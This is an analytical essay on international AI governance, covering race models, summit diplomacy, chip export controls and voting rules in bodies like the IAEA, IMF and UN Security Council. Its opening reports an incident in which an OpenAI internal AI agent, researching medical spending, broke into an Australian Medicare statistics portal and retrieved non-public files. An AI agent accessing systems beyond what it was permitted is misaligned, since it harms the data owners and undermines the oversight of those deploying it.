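The people exposed to a dangerous technology may have no say in how it is controlled. Australia had a mild experience of this in 2026. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal AI agent at OpenAI, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to obtain non-public data from a health institute, then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and retrieved both public and non-public files.

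Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had found and recorded the incident while reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the email until the following afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the email nine days after OpenAI sent it.

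Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach later that month and said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). His deputy, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the formal notice.

The harm was small. Marles said that the portal held only aggregated data, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Australia was also responsible for some of the delay, and Albanese wanted to know why government systems had missed the breach. The incident is relevant because Australia depended on a foreign company to discover the breach, decide whether it was worth reporting and choose whom to tell.

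Defenders of leadership by major powers could argue that Australia needed strong American leadership, and that a place in international talks would not have helped. Australia lacked a rule that required OpenAI to report, and the United States is the country best placed to impose one on an American company.

Whether Washington should also lead depends on what it would lead on. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China had agreed to set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. If that channel had existed in June and covered only those two countries, it would not have carried a warning to Canberra. An agreement between the two major powers protects other countries only from the dangers those powers choose to include.

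Australia also has options outside international talks. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reported that the government has accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach and plans a regulator that can evaluate models and penalise companies. The review also recommended a deadline for reporting breaches. A rich country can make such rules a condition of access to its market. A poorer country may find that harder, so Australia's response doesn't remove the objection for most of the world.

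### How leadership can last too long or end too soon

A leader might also use an agreement to protect its lead in AI. Suppose a treaty banned all training runs larger than those already completed. The ban might reduce the danger, and it would apply to every country. But the state with the best existing models would keep them, and nobody could legally overtake it with a larger training run.

China-linked experts already suspect American policy of something similar. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, accuses unnamed countries of seeking strategic advantage through export controls and "technological blockades", and calls for a framework centred on the United Nations. A Chinese institution has its own reasons to object to limits on China's chip supply, as Molotov had his for objecting to Baruch's plan.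 But a state that suspects a trap may refuse to join even if there isn't one.

The best reply is that any limit favours whoever is ahead when it starts. If that ruled out an agreement, states could never limit a technology until they were all equal in it, by which time it might be too late. This is a good reason to tolerate some advantage. But permanent advantage may matter more in AI than it did with nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe note that extra bombs add little once a country can reliably retaliate after an attack, while AI has no obvious point at which further progress stops being strategically valuable. A rival would therefore find a limit easier to accept if the parties had to renegotiate it after a few years.

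Leadership can also end too soon. Baruch offered American cooperation "subject of course to our constitutional processes", so a later vote in Washington could have undone what he promised. President Woodrow Wilson helped design the League of Nations after the First World War, but the Senate kept the United States out of it. The United States left the Paris climate agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 after a change of president, and began leaving again in 2025. China doesn't have competitive national elections, but its leaders can also change policy, and with less public debate to warn other states.

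A change of government can end any state's participation, but the damage is worse if that state leads, because it may take the funding, staff and meeting place with it. Defenders of American leadership can answer that an institution may outlast the politics that produced it. Backovsky and Bryson give the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments. The Reagan administration rejected the idea in 1985, but American and international officials persuaded it to support the panel's creation in 1988. The panel kept publishing reports under American governments hostile to climate policy. It had members and scientists in many countries, which made it less dependent on Washington.

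### What officials mean by leadership

UN Secretary-General António Guterres evidently does not object to a major power proposing and hosting an AI organisation. At the launch of WAICO in Shanghai, he called it a "natural development" of an earlier proposal by China's president, Xi Jinping. He also said there that a handful of countries cannot govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to KBC (2026), Kenya's public broadcaster, but this complaint is about who may take part in decisions.

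Rebecca Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that technology companies helped to found, takes a similar view. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) contrasts a G7 meeting of leaders and technology executives with the UN's scientific panel on AI, and offers ICAO as an example of what governments can build together. Her example is also compatible with a strong state convening the others, since the United States invited the other governments to the 1944 conference that led to ICAO.

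Before a presidential meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent spoke of reconciling "the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership". He was describing two countries that already lead because their technology is ahead. President Trump used the word in the same sense in September, when he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Having the best technology is not one of the four roles a state can take in an agreement, and wanting to keep that advantage may give a state a reason to avoid limits.

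Guterres and Bessent therefore disagree less directly than their words suggest. A person can believe both that the two most advanced countries have special duties and that every country should have a seat. These views would conflict if those duties gave the two countries the right to decide for everyone else, but Bessent did not claim that in his reported remarks.

### Which kind of leadership the arguments support

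None of the arguments supports all four kinds of leadership at once.

| Argument | What it supports | What it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Major powers join only on terms they helped write | A share in setting the agenda | Terms that one of them writes alone |
| They have the knowledge | A large part in technical drafting | Keeping that knowledge from other parties |
| They bear the cost | A strong say over their own obligations | Little, though it gives no right to rule others |
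| One strong state can supply order | Founding, funding or hosting an institution | Waiting for every state to contribute equally |
| The regulated party writes the rules | Outside drafters and reviewers | Sole control of the agenda |
| Those exposed have no say | Votes or consultation for other states | Extra decision power over shared risks |
| A leader can fix its advantage | A leader that accepts limits first | Permanent privileges |
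| A change of government can end the commitment | Several funders and hosts | Dependence on one state |

Extra decision-making power is the form of leadership with the weakest support. The United States and China might obtain it because an agreement needs to include them, but the better arguments for their leadership concern expertise, money and drafting, none of which requires a larger vote. The argument that states bearing more of the burden should have more say comes closest to justifying one, but it applies only to decisions about what each state must do itself.

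Accepting limits first would do the most to reduce the suspicion that defeated the Baruch Plan, but it is also the role that major powers have the least reason to want. A major power could start with a much smaller step than halting frontier training, such as requiring its developers to warn any foreign government whose systems their agents had entered. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have told the Australian parliament they would welcome a law on reporting such breaches. The United States could impose that duty on American companies without waiting for China.

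## How national development and global safety come into conflict

When a government makes its AI developers take precautions, they slow down, but the whole world benefits from the added safety. If a rival is close behind, the government may fear that precautions will let the rival overtake it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this fear into a mathematical model in which each developer chooses to risk a disaster that all of them want to avoid.

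### The race model

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the losers' precautions.

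Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the others. A team doesn't care who wins if its enmity is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if its enmity is 1. µ is how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. When µ is large, a team that skips precautions rarely overtakes a more capable one.

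In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The team keeps cutting until the gain equals the loss:

*se*/µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*en*)

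If µ is at least *en*, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise, the chance of a disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*).

With two teams, and µ and *e* both equal to 1, each team sets its safety at 1/2, so the chance of a disaster is 50%. Because both cut safety equally, each still wins half the time. If both took full precautions, their odds of winning would be the same, there would be no risk of disaster, and each team's expected payoff would be 0.5 instead of 0.25. They don't choose full precautions on their own, because a team that expects its rival to be completely safe does better by being slightly less safe.

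Armstrong and colleagues consider only the interests of the teams in the race. A country outside the race that doesn't care who wins would want full precautions, however much the teams dislike each other. The teams also want full precautions when their enmity is 0, but when it is high enough, they accept risks that the outside country would refuse.

The model has two other versions, one in which teams know their own capability and one in which teams know everyone's. In the formulas below, *x* is a team's capability and Δ is the leader's margin over the second-place team. Safety cannot exceed 1.

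| What each team knows | Safety it chooses | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en), if µ is below en |
| Its own capability | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)], if µ is below en − e + 1 |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e, for the leader | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)], if µ is below e; if not, add (µ − e)^(n+1)/[e(n + 1)µ^n] |

With µ at 1, these formulas give the following chances of disaster:

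| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Enmity raises the risk in every column, and extra teams usually do too. Armstrong and colleagues found one exception: when teams know only their own capability and µ is high, adding teams makes it less likely that a weak, reckless one wins. Later work on companies by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), is similar to the general result: splitting a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed.

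Teams racing to develop AI are safest when they know nothing about where they stand. A leader that knows its margin takes precautions in proportion to it, so it is safe when comfortably ahead but very dangerous when its lead is narrow. The American lead over China, at least in test scores, is narrow enough to be a worry.

### Rivals that can watch each other

In this model, each team chooses once, and one victory decides the whole contest. Real developers can slow down, see what a rival does and speed up again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is low enough, they race. If it is high, racing by both is no longer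 an equilibrium, meaning that at least one firm would do better by changing course. The leader can then pause until either safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result, in which the players race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. An important difference is that the winner gets a large advantage, so waiting is worth little to a player who might come second. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms earn profits throughout, and one that falls behind can catch up. Fear of disaster may therefore restrain a race only if the racers don't believe that coming first is decisive.

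Information can also help when rivals can respond to it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can stop permanently. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point, because each knows that if it stops, its rival will too. If detection is too slow, both may continue until disaster strikes. Trust also matters, because firms that strongly suspect their rival will never stop always race to disaster. At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can do harm at first, because it tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop.

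These results are compatible with those of Armstrong and colleagues, who assume that each team chooses only once. A team that can't respond later can use knowledge of a rival's strength only to decide how much safety to give up. Firms that keep watching each other can respond to a rival's restraint by holding back too. For an agreement between states, continuing inspection would therefore be more useful than a single exchange of information about who is ahead.

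People may also take more risks when they are losing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development over safe development. Participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. An experiment on individuals is weak evidence of how a government would behave, but a model of races between states gives a similar result. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that a state that is behind will cut corners on safety if its rivals are very hostile and it is close enough to have a chance of winning.

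### Whether sharing safety knowledge lowers the risk

If racing makes developers careless, giving all of them better safety methods can help less than expected. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe show that when a dangerous technology becomes safer, states may start using it, an effect known as risk compensation.

Suppose a state can deploy a cautious system with a 5% risk of disaster or a more powerful one with a 30% risk, and it chooses the cautious one. A foreign laboratory then publishes a technique that cuts the powerful system's risk to 15%. If the state decides this risk is acceptable and switches to the powerful system, the safety advance has tripled the chance of disaster from 5% to 15%. A technique that cut the risk to 3% would not have raised the chance of disaster, because the powerful system would then be safer than the cautious one.

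*Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain, but that a race remains possible even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI can. Safety research is still worth sharing, but a joint research programme is a poor substitute for limits on what developers do with the results.

Rivals also have reasons to keep some safety research to themselves. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that such research may make AI more capable as well as safer, and may expose national secrets. For example, a team estimating how much damage AI-assisted hackers could do to a country might need detailed knowledge of that country's digital infrastructure.

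*The IAEA Solution* describes a more selective exchange, in which the leading state shares some technical discoveries and the lagging state agrees in return not to pursue one kind of technology. Such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing, presumably because the lagging state would lose access to the discoveries if it broke its promise. Sharing knowledge on this condition avoids some of the problems with giving it away unconditionally.

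### The United States: no brakes, and fewer chips for China

Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said at the UN in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI (Axios, 2025). According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, the United States was alone in pushing back. In a statement to the UN on military AI, it called efforts to control AI through global bodies "counterproductive".

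A government can reject UN control without wanting to neglect safety. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) argued that centralised management in the name of safety could lead to tyranny, which is an objection about power. But he also described American policy as a strategy for "winning the AI race" and said a focus on safety and "speculative risks" inhibits competition. If the US government believes there is a race to win, it is closer to the model in which fear of catastrophe does not restrain anyone.

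In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already ahead. Late that month, President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). He was publicly less willing to slow development than the executives whose companies he would have had to restrain.

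The clearest American action came on 16 November 2026, when the Commerce Department tightened its controls on AI chips. The United States already banned sales of its most advanced chips to China to keep an edge over its rival (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*), but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries' data centres. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that this remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

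According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's guide to the new US rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule also covers indirect customers, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by renting through a foreign subsidiary. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need licences as well, because the US government thinks chips sent there are more likely to be diverted. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt from that requirement but must report monthly.

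Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen three days after the announcement. Beijing had threatened countermeasures in the meantime, but in its account of the meeting it called for more coordination on AI safety and did not mention the chip restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Trump and Xi also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said this had "nothing to do with competition" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He was probably right, and that may be why they could agree. Either country can keep a human in charge of a military operation, or warn the other about an AI accident, without having to train smaller models. A limit on frontier training would slow both countries down,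 and neither has accepted one.

### Whether a lead can protect others

Bessent also defended the competition itself, saying American laboratories needed to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using in cyberattacks. On this view, a careful country's lead benefits everyone because a less careful country would otherwise be ahead.

The race model partly supports him. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between teams (Δ/*e*), so a larger lead makes the leader more careful. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader takes full precautions. Chip controls that widened the American lead could therefore make even China safer.

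But export controls may also increase enmity. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.4 and enmity is 0.8, so safety is 0.5. If the controls widen the lead to 0.5 but raise enmity to 1, safety is still 0.5. A hostile state that has fallen behind but can still catch up may also start cutting corners on safety, as in the model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that a country benefits from racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. The paper argues that they may overestimate the rewards of winning, and that one country's decision to race makes its opponents more likely to race too. If the second point is right, China might develop AGI more slowly if the United States didn't race,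 a possibility the prisoner's dilemma leaves out.

Whether a lead improves safety therefore depends largely on how the leader uses it. The race model assumes that a leader with time to spare will use it for precautions, but a real government could use it to get further ahead, especially if it has promised not to slow down. The November rule restricts what Chinese companies can rent, but it doesn't require American developers to spend the time they gain on testing. The argument for a protective lead would be much stronger if outsiders could check that American developers were using the time that way.

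### China and the European Union

Chinese policy officially pairs development with security. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, give equal emphasis to both. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Security includes political security, so the measures also forbid content that undermines the state.

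These duties are stricter than those American federal law imposes on chatbots, but they apply only to services for the public in mainland China. The measures exempt AI that a company researches or develops but does not offer to that public, so a developer could train a dangerous model for internal use without breaking them. China can tightly regulate what its citizens see and still pursue frontier AI as fast as its supply of chips allows.

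China's opposition to the chip restrictions is consistent with a conflict between national development and global safety, but it doesn't prove that Beijing's concern about safety is false. A government that mainly wanted less frontier training in the world might welcome a shortage of chips, even its own. But a government that doubted its rival would ever slow down would want the chips even if it cared about safety. For the same reason, Washington's position doesn't prove that its concern is false either.

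The European Union has less at stake in the AI race, but it has also delayed some of its rules. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in July postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to December 2027 and August 2028. Most of the duties had been due to start in August 2026.

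The delay is only indirect evidence about frontier AI, because the Act covers developers of general-purpose models in separate provisions. European officials also argued that companies could not comply until technical standards were ready. Still, the same package added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, effective December 2026. The EU gave businesses more time where compliance was expensive, but acted quickly against a serious harm that few legitimate businesses had reason to defend.

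### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

As the AI summits moved from host to host, their titles changed from safety to action and then to impact.

| Summit | Host's emphasis | Text | Who endorsed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Dangers of frontier AI | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024, which Britain co-hosted | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Seoul Declaration and a separate ministerial statement | Ten countries and the EU for the declaration, 27 and the EU for the statement; China endorsed neither |
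| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025, which India co-chaired | Investment, public-interest AI and sustainability | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | About 60 signatories, including China; the United States and Britain refused |
| India AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | Access to AI and its use for development | New Delhi Declaration | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China |

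Each summit host stood to gain from the subject it chose. Britain was setting up a national institute to test frontier models and wanted to be a centre for that work. In Seoul, South Korea gave innovation a place on the agenda alongside safety, although 16 companies also made voluntary safety commitments there, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai. France, the home of Mistral AI, used its summit to announce €109 billion of investment in AI. India, which has a vast number of potential users but no leading frontier developer, concentrated on spreading AI's benefits.

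Governments other than the hosts also influenced the summits. A new American administration took office a few weeks before the Paris summit, where Vice President JD Vance argued for opportunity over safety. Kratsios welcomed the change in the summits' names from "safety" to "action" to "impact", but doubted that the new names were "much more than cosmetic" while other forums kept what he called an atmosphere of fear. Britain's priorities were also shifting, and days after the Paris summit it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

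Britain's refusal to sign the statement in Paris, where it was a guest, is perhaps the best evidence that a summit's host influences what gets agreed. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Fifteen months earlier, when Britain was the host, it had obtained a declaration about catastrophic harm from almost thirty governments.

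The summit's host mainly influenced what was discussed and could not make major powers accept limits. The United States and China both endorsed the non-binding Bletchley and New Delhi texts, but agreement on such general language is weak evidence that their interests had moved closer.

### Safety first, or access first

In the first half of 2026, the UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions from organisations and individuals about what its new dialogue on AI should focus on. IT-Online reported that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building means help acquiring the skills, equipment and institutions a country needs to use and govern AI.

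This is weaker evidence than it seems that governments care more about development than their citizens do. Respondents chose to take part, and people and organisations worried about AI may have been more likely to do so. IT-Online's report does not give the number of submissions from each group, so it is unclear how many governments took part or whether most of them were poor. A ranking also does not show how close the choices were, so a government that put safety a near second would count the same as one that barely mentioned it.

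Poorer governments may have good reasons to put access to AI first. A country without a frontier developer can do little about dangerous training, but it can do something about a shortage of engineers or computing power, which already harms its people. If AI can improve health care or farming, delaying its use also harms people.

The United States has an interest in encouraging this view. In New Delhi, Kratsios argued that a focus on speculative risks isolates developing countries, and he offered them finance and technical volunteers to help them adopt American AI. The offer would bring American companies more customers, but it would also address two real obstacles, the price of the technology and the lack of people who can deploy it.

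Access and safety also overlap. A government that cannot test a model or respond to an incident can do little to protect its people from either, so training officials to do both would count as capacity-building and safety work.

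## How international organisations give powerful states seats, votes and vetoes

Under a frontier AI agreement, states that put access first would still have to make decisions with states that put safety first. Powerful states have usually wanted more than an equal say in such decisions, and six older organisations have given it to them.

| Organisation | Privilege | Who gets it | Can one state block a decision? | Who can take it away? |
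|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | 13 designated seats on a board of 35 | States most advanced in atomic technology, worldwide or in their region | No | The outgoing board, each year |
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | A reserved category on a council of 36 | States of chief importance in air transport | No | All members, every three years |
| International Maritime Organization (IMO) | 20 seats on a council of 40 | States with the largest interest in shipping services or seaborne trade | No | All members, every two years |
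| International Monetary Fund (IMF) | Extra votes | States that subscribe more money | The United States, where 85% of votes are necessary | Members with 85% of votes |
| Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) | Extra votes | States that hold more shares | China, where 75% of votes are necessary | Members with 75% of votes |
| UN Security Council | A permanent seat and a veto | China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States | Each of the five, except on procedure | An amendment that all five ratify |

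A state can lose its seat in the first three organisations against its will. In the other three, a state that can block decisions can also block most attempts to take that power away.

### Seats for the most capable

Article VI of the IAEA statute requires the outgoing board to designate the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", which includes producing raw materials such as uranium. The board also designates the most advanced member from each of eight world regions not represented among the ten. The General Conference, in which every IAEA member sits, elects the other 22 board members for two years, and most of them cannot stand again immediately. Each board member has one vote. Most decisions need a simple majority, but the budget needs two-thirds.

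Advanced states therefore get effectively permanent seats rather than extra votes. During a 1969 review of the board, the United States said the designated seats already worked as "11 de facto permanent members", according to *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, Mayhew's (2026) history of the board's membership. The designated states could also block a budget together, because it needs 24 votes if all 35 members vote, and the elected members have only 22. But the designated states include rivals that seldom vote together, and the board normally seeks consensus, although Fyhr (2024) notes in *Steering the Atoms for Peace and Development* that it has voted more often in recent years.

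The designated seats helped to bring in the states with reactors, uranium and engineers. In the 1956 negotiations, Belgium argued that producers had a right to seats because there would be no agency without them. India's delegate warned that a few industrial countries would dominate the board and create "a colonial situation as bad or worse" than any before it. Egypt wanted states that claimed superiority in atomic energy to prove it. The first board had two seats for lesser uranium producers, including Belgium, but an amendment abolished that category in 1973. Taiwan makes almost all leading AI chips, so it would have as good a claim to a supplier's seat on an AI council as Belgium had, though Beijing would certainly object.

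The structure of the International Atomic Energy Agency's board mostly disadvantaged states without advanced nuclear industries. The share of members on the board fell from 38% in 1957 (23 of 60) to 20% by 2023 (35 of 178). African, Middle Eastern and South Asian members began asking for more elected seats in 1977. In 1984, with that request still unmet, the board agreed unanimously and without discussion to create another designated seat for China.

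In 1999 the General Conference approved a board of 43, but two-thirds of the agency's members must accept the change before it takes effect. Only 68 had done so by 2025. The number required rises as new states join, and went from 96 in 2007 to 120 in 2025. Mayhew also counts twelve members that belong to no regional group and so cannot stand for election. Kazakhstan spent more than thirty years in this position before the Far East group let it in.

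Another weakness of giving seats to the most advanced state in each region is that this state may not represent the region. From 1957, the board designated South Africa on this basis. In the IAEA's *Designation of Members to the Board of Governors* (1976), the General Conference asked the board to review the designation because the apartheid government could not represent Africa. South Africa replied, in the IAEA's *A Communication from the Delegate of South Africa* (1976), that the statute allowed the board to consider only nuclear advancement and location. South Africa had a strong case on the wording, but the board gave the seat to Egypt in 1977.

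When the General Conference debated South Africa's credentials in 1979, Egypt's delegate said the South African government wanted nuclear weapons, according to the IAEA record. South Africa's president confirmed this in 1993, when he disclosed that the country had built six bombs and later dismantled them. The statute had given South Africa a board seat for the same expertise that made it dangerous, and the board could remove it only by interpreting the rule loosely. An AI council that reserved seats for the most capable states would need a ground other than capability for removing one of them. South Africa regained a designated seat after apartheid and chaired the board in 2016–17, according to MyPressportal's *South Africa successfully concludes its term as Chair* (2017).

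ICAO makes removal much easier. Article 50(b) of its founding treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, calls for adequate representation of "the States of chief importance in air transport", of other states that provide the most navigation facilities, and of all major regions. But every member votes on every seat. The council adopts safety standards by a two-thirds majority, and these take effect unless most member states register disapproval. A state that cannot comply with a standard may notify ICAO of the difference. Major aviation states can therefore apply their expertise early, without every country having to negotiate every technical detail.

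In October 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia received 80 of the 86 votes it needed and lost its seat on the council that writes aviation standards. It failed to regain the seat in 2025. The votes let other states penalise Russia without expelling it, but they left the council without a country that lies under many of the shortest routes between Europe and Asia. An AI council that voted out China or the United States would lose much more.

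The IMO reserves ten council seats for states with the largest interest in providing international shipping services and ten for those with the largest interest in seaborne trade. The other twenty go to states with special maritime interests, with every major region represented. This keeps the countries whose ships and cargoes are at stake involved in its work. Here too, the members elect all forty council states, and Russia lost its seat in the December 2023 election.

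The original treaty of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) gave at least eight of the fourteen seats on its safety committee to the "largest ship-owning nations". In 1959 the members did not elect Liberia and Panama, which ranked third and eighth by registered tonnage, because foreigners owned most of the ships that flew their flags. The International Court of Justice advised in 1960, by nine votes to five, that registered tonnage was the correct test and that the members had set up the committee improperly. This opinion clarified the measure, but it also favoured countries that attracted foreign shipowners by imposing few requirements on them. An AI council that ranked states by compute would similarly have to decide whether an American company's data centre in Malaysia counted for the United States or for Malaysia.

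### Votes for money

In the IMF, which lends to countries that cannot pay their foreign debts, a member's votes depend mainly on its quota, the amount it contributes to the fund. Members share 5.5% of the votes equally and the rest in proportion to their quotas. The United States has 17.4% of the quotas, which gives it about 16.5% of all votes.

Most IMF decisions need only a simple majority, which the United States cannot block alone. But changing quotas or amending the founding articles takes 85% of the votes. If every other country votes in favour, the total is:

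100% − 16.5% = 83.5%

The proposal fails by 1.5 points. At this threshold, any member with a share above 15% can block a proposal, and no other member has that much. Japan and China have about 6% each and Germany has about 5%, so the three could block a proposal together.

Until 1978, amending the articles took 80% of the votes, so a member needed more than 20% to block an amendment alone. As the American share fell towards 20%, the members raised the threshold to 85%. A country in relative decline can therefore keep its veto if it negotiates a higher threshold in time.

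Extra votes gave the United States, the IMF's largest subscriber, a reason to keep its money in the fund, but they also let it hold up reform. In December 2010, the IMF's governors approved a plan to double total quotas and shift more than six percentage points of quota shares to emerging and developing economies. The Obama administration supported the plan, but Congress did not approve it until December 2015, and the changes took effect the following month. An AI agreement that gave the United States a similar share of votes could let Congress delay changes to the agreement's rules in the same way.

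China was among the countries waiting for those quotas, and many observers count the delay among its reasons for founding the AIIB, which opened in 2016. It has about 26.5% of the bank's votes. Important decisions, including amendments to the bank's articles and increases in its capital, need two-thirds of the members with at least 75% of the votes. Without China, the others have:

100% − 26.5% = 73.5%

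China has 26.5% of the votes, narrowly above the 25% at which it would lose its veto. Its share would fall to 25% if the other members gained votes equal to 6% of the current total and China gained none. New members can bring some extra votes, but a capital increase that gave the others many more shares would need a majority that China can block.

China subscribed almost $30 billion of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank's $100 billion in capital, and Britain, France and Germany joined despite American objections. The disadvantage for other members is China's influence over the bank's management. Electing a president takes a 75% majority, which China has enough votes to block, and both presidents so far have been former Chinese vice-ministers of finance. In 2023 the bank's Canadian communications chief, Bob Pickard, resigned and alleged that Communist Party members dominated it. The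 bank denied this and said an internal review had found no evidence for it, but Canada suspended its dealings with the bank. The choice of presidents is much firmer evidence of China's privilege than Pickard's allegation, and it resembles the American hold on the World Bank presidency.

### The Security Council veto

Under the UN Charter, any Security Council decision that is not procedural needs the support of nine of the fifteen members. Any of the five permanent members can block such a decision by voting against it, but an abstention does not block it. Unlike a blocking share, this veto does not depend on a current measure of strength, because the Charter names the five states and cannot be amended unless all of them ratify the change.

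The veto brought all the major powers into one organisation after the Second World War, because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would have accepted a Security Council that could order military action against its wishes. The drafters thus avoided the problem of the League of Nations, which the United States never joined, but they also left the council unable to act against its strongest members. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, eleven members voted for a resolution deploring the invasion, three abstained and Russia vetoed it.

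Two months later, the General Assembly decided to meet after each veto to debate the matter. This makes a veto more embarrassing but doesn't overturn it. In an AI agreement, a similar veto would do the most harm when the danger came from a permanent member's own developer.

### An AI council with twenty members

Suppose that twenty states form a council to regulate frontier AI. State A has 70% of their combined compute and state B has 10%. C, D and E have 4% each, and the other fifteen share the remaining 8%. Only A to E produce advanced AI. The council is voting on a safety rule that would require an independent test before any very large training run.

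A body of 20 states could vote in at least three ways. It could give each state one vote and require two-thirds, or 14 votes. It could weight votes by compute and require 75% of the weighted vote. Or it could use a double majority, in which a proposal must win separately among the AI-producing states and among all states. The table includes an ordinary double majority and a stricter one.

| To pass, the safety rule needs | Can A block alone? | Can B block alone? | Can A and B block together? | Can the fifteen non-producers block together? |
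|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 states | No | No | No | Yes |
| 75% of compute | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 3 of 5 producers and 11 of 20 states | No | No | No | Yes |
| 4 of 5 producers and 11 of 20 states | No | No | Yes | Yes |

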